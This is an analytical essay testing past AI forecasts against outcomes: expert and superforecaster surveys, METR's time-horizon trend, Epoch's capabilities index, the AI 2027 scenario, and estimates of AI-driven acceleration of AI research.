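On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The four results aren't independent tests, because general improvements in language models contributed to all of them. They are still evidence that skilled generalists underestimated AI progress more than people who knew the field did.

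The same groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The scores for Kahn and Wiener's list are similar, in that most physical technologies fell short of 1960s projections and electronics was the large field that exceeded one.

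Across all the questions, two simple rules did better than the individual forecasters: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so their success doesn't mean that a straight line would have predicted the jump on MATH.

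The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks. A correct forecast of the MATH score is therefore little reason to put more trust in the same person's forecasts for 2100.

Experts were still underestimating benchmark progress at the end of 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025 and included a question about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%, and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

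That conclusion is probably right, but the example is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A system with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly have got that score. The reader added that the earlier leaders had solved only one problem each, but these were three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI systems had already solved.

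Forecasters did better in a survey by the website AI Digest at the end of 2024. Epoch AI reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on four benchmarks and about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Ajeya Cotra, who had made the biological-anchors forecast, also took part, and reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. So forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark progress, and anyone who raised every forecast to allow for the earlier misses would have overshot on some of these questions.

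### Extending METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known AI trend, and enough time has passed to test forecasts made from it. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

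The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI system works or which jobs it could do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a program can mark the answers. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task may take much less time for someone who knows the project. A system also doesn't have an even chance on every task near its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

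Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. METR's first published trend had a doubling time of about 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so extending that trend gives

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours.

METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours, almost four times the forecast. That is a difference of 1.9 doublings, so the 12-hour horizon arrived about 13 months earlier than forecast.

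In January 2026 METR estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days, using models released since 2024. Starting from the same 60 minutes, this gives about 15 hours, much closer to the result. But that estimate wasn't available in February 2025, because METR fitted it to models that came out later. A fairer test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in the January table, with a horizon of 320 minutes.

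| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 months | 7 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 89 days | 15 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 89 days | 9.4 hours |

The table includes a four-month row because some people who studied METR's data in spring 2025 already thought progress had sped up to about that pace. Their forecasts would have been closer than one based on the long-run trend, but still too low. Cotra knew about the faster trend when she made her forecasts for 2026 in January, but by early March she thought her time-horizon forecast was clearly too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

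METR changed its tasks and methods during the year, but the effects were far too small to account for a fourfold miss. In its January revision, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, removed or repaired some faulty tasks, and switched to different testing software. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the new set. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

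The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's first published estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The old trend's 3.2 hours falls well below that interval, but forecasts of 9 and 15 hours both fall within it, so the data can't show which was better. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, which left few failures to fit, so a handful of long tasks determined where the curve crossed 50% success.

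In February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Anyone who draws the trend through later points is relying partly on uncertain measurements from a few tasks.

Equal proportional increases in human time may not add equal difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost as METR had assumed. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

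This could explain some of the rapid growth in early 2024, when the leading models were passing through the easy range. It can't explain the rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours, because that rise began above the easy range. Progress on these tasks did speed up compared with the long-run trend.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse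 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Epoch's index has been steadier

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't run out of hard tasks as quickly as a single benchmark does. Epoch assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150.

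Epoch found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before. Extending that rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167. The earlier, slower rate would have given 158 or 159. This test is slightly too easy because Epoch estimated the faster rate from data that ran to December 2025, which included the first few months of the forecast period, though most of that period came later.

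Epoch's steady index is consistent with METR's steep curve, because a gain of a fixed number of points a year on Epoch's scale can correspond to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. Progress on both measures also sped up around 2024, and in both cases a forecaster who used only the newer data did much better. In early 2025, though, it was hard to tell that the faster pace would last, because a year of fast progress could also have been luck.

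### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran ahead

People who expect very rapid progress have also made checkable predictions. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, and found that progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around May 2029.

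The scenario was only roughly a median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its overall timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the group wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so comparing the average pace of progress is a fairer test than counting the details that came true.

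That average covers very different results. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders says that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario. The worst result was for uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project says its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, uplift was about where the group had thought it was at the beginning of the year. Much of the error therefore came from the starting estimate rather than the predicted rate of change.

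The group moved its expected dates later and then earlier. By November 2026 it again thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, as in the scenario. A forecaster who had stretched the whole timeline by the 65% ratio in early 2026 might want to shorten it less than a year later.

Some bolder predictions failed. The collection *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the scorer marked mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not. People collect predictions like these because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often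 optimists are wrong.

### When AI does AI research

The trends above come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI now does a growing share of it, better models could speed up work on the next ones, and past rates would then underestimate future progress. A forecaster who abandons a base rate for this reason needs evidence that this feedback exists and some idea of its strength.

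The companies' own figures suggest that it exists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of them:

- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
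- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these come from companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Lines of code and computing time also measure activity more than results.

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence, because outsiders spent 11 weeks investigating inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

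Few people had predicted such a large change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Growth has not tripled, but it has nearly doubled at one leading company after little more than a year, so those probabilities look low.

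The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That would also fit Epoch's public index, which has stayed near its trend. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, but readers can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

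Even a true doubling of speed would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stop growing. In their model, this happens if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better methods on capability > 1.

The return to research is the rate at which training methods improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, so this term is about 1. They use Epoch's data to estimate that the effect of better methods on capability is about 6.5. The product of the three terms therefore exceeds 1 only if the middle term, the effect of capability on research productivity, is above 1/6.5, which means each extra point on Epoch's index would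 have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

To see whether it does, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, even using a fourfold figure that they think is very likely an overestimate. They also think the effect per point has been growing, so they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

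Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With a 9% gain per point, the product is a little under 0.6. If that held, and if researchers and computing kept growing as before, methods in the model would eventually improve more than twice as fast as without the feedback. METR's 1.9-fold speed-up is therefore about what strong but limited feedback might produce.

Newer self-reports would give a higher figure. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5. By the same arithmetic, that doubling would pass the threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. But the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or faster individual work speeds up research as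 a whole by much less, perhaps because computing power still limits how fast experiments can run.

The calculation is also rough. Cunningham and a co-author call it "very loose" in METR (2026), a set of notes on the paper, and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. By contrast, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme outcome, in which capabilities head towards infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. That outcome would require the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If building and testing each new model always takes at least three months, for example, there can be at most four generations a year, however much each one improves on the last.

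At 15 points a year, the best public score on Epoch's index would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 182 in September 2027. If the whole public frontier sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, the score would reach about 195. Companies could keep their best models private, so a score near 182 would be evidence against a general acceleration only if outsiders knew that companies weren't withholding much better models.

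### Work that is harder to mark

Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. It takes much longer to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. The weak scores on judgement in METR's November results fit this expectation.

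Naam criticizes charts like METR's using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reads the data as showing that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than the charts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam attributes the gap to people building benchmarks from tasks that are easy to score, while real work is messier.

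Naam's evidence from the two companies is closer to everyday work than any benchmark, but his comparison of growth rates covers only four months at OpenAI. Staff may also give better models harder work, which would lower the success rate at a given task length and hide some of the improvement. He used little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company had not published comparable records.

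The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be slow even if its capabilities grow quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Hospitals and courts would likewise have to change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, however good their AI models are. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more open-ended tests were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

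The evidence on adoption is mixed. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than both Cotra and *AI 2027* predicted, so some customers are adopting AI very quickly. Both can be true if programmers and a few other groups use AI heavily while most firms have barely changed how they work.

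Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between a benchmark result and a change in national productivity. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI itself, because an AI company can start using a new model in its own research the day training ends.
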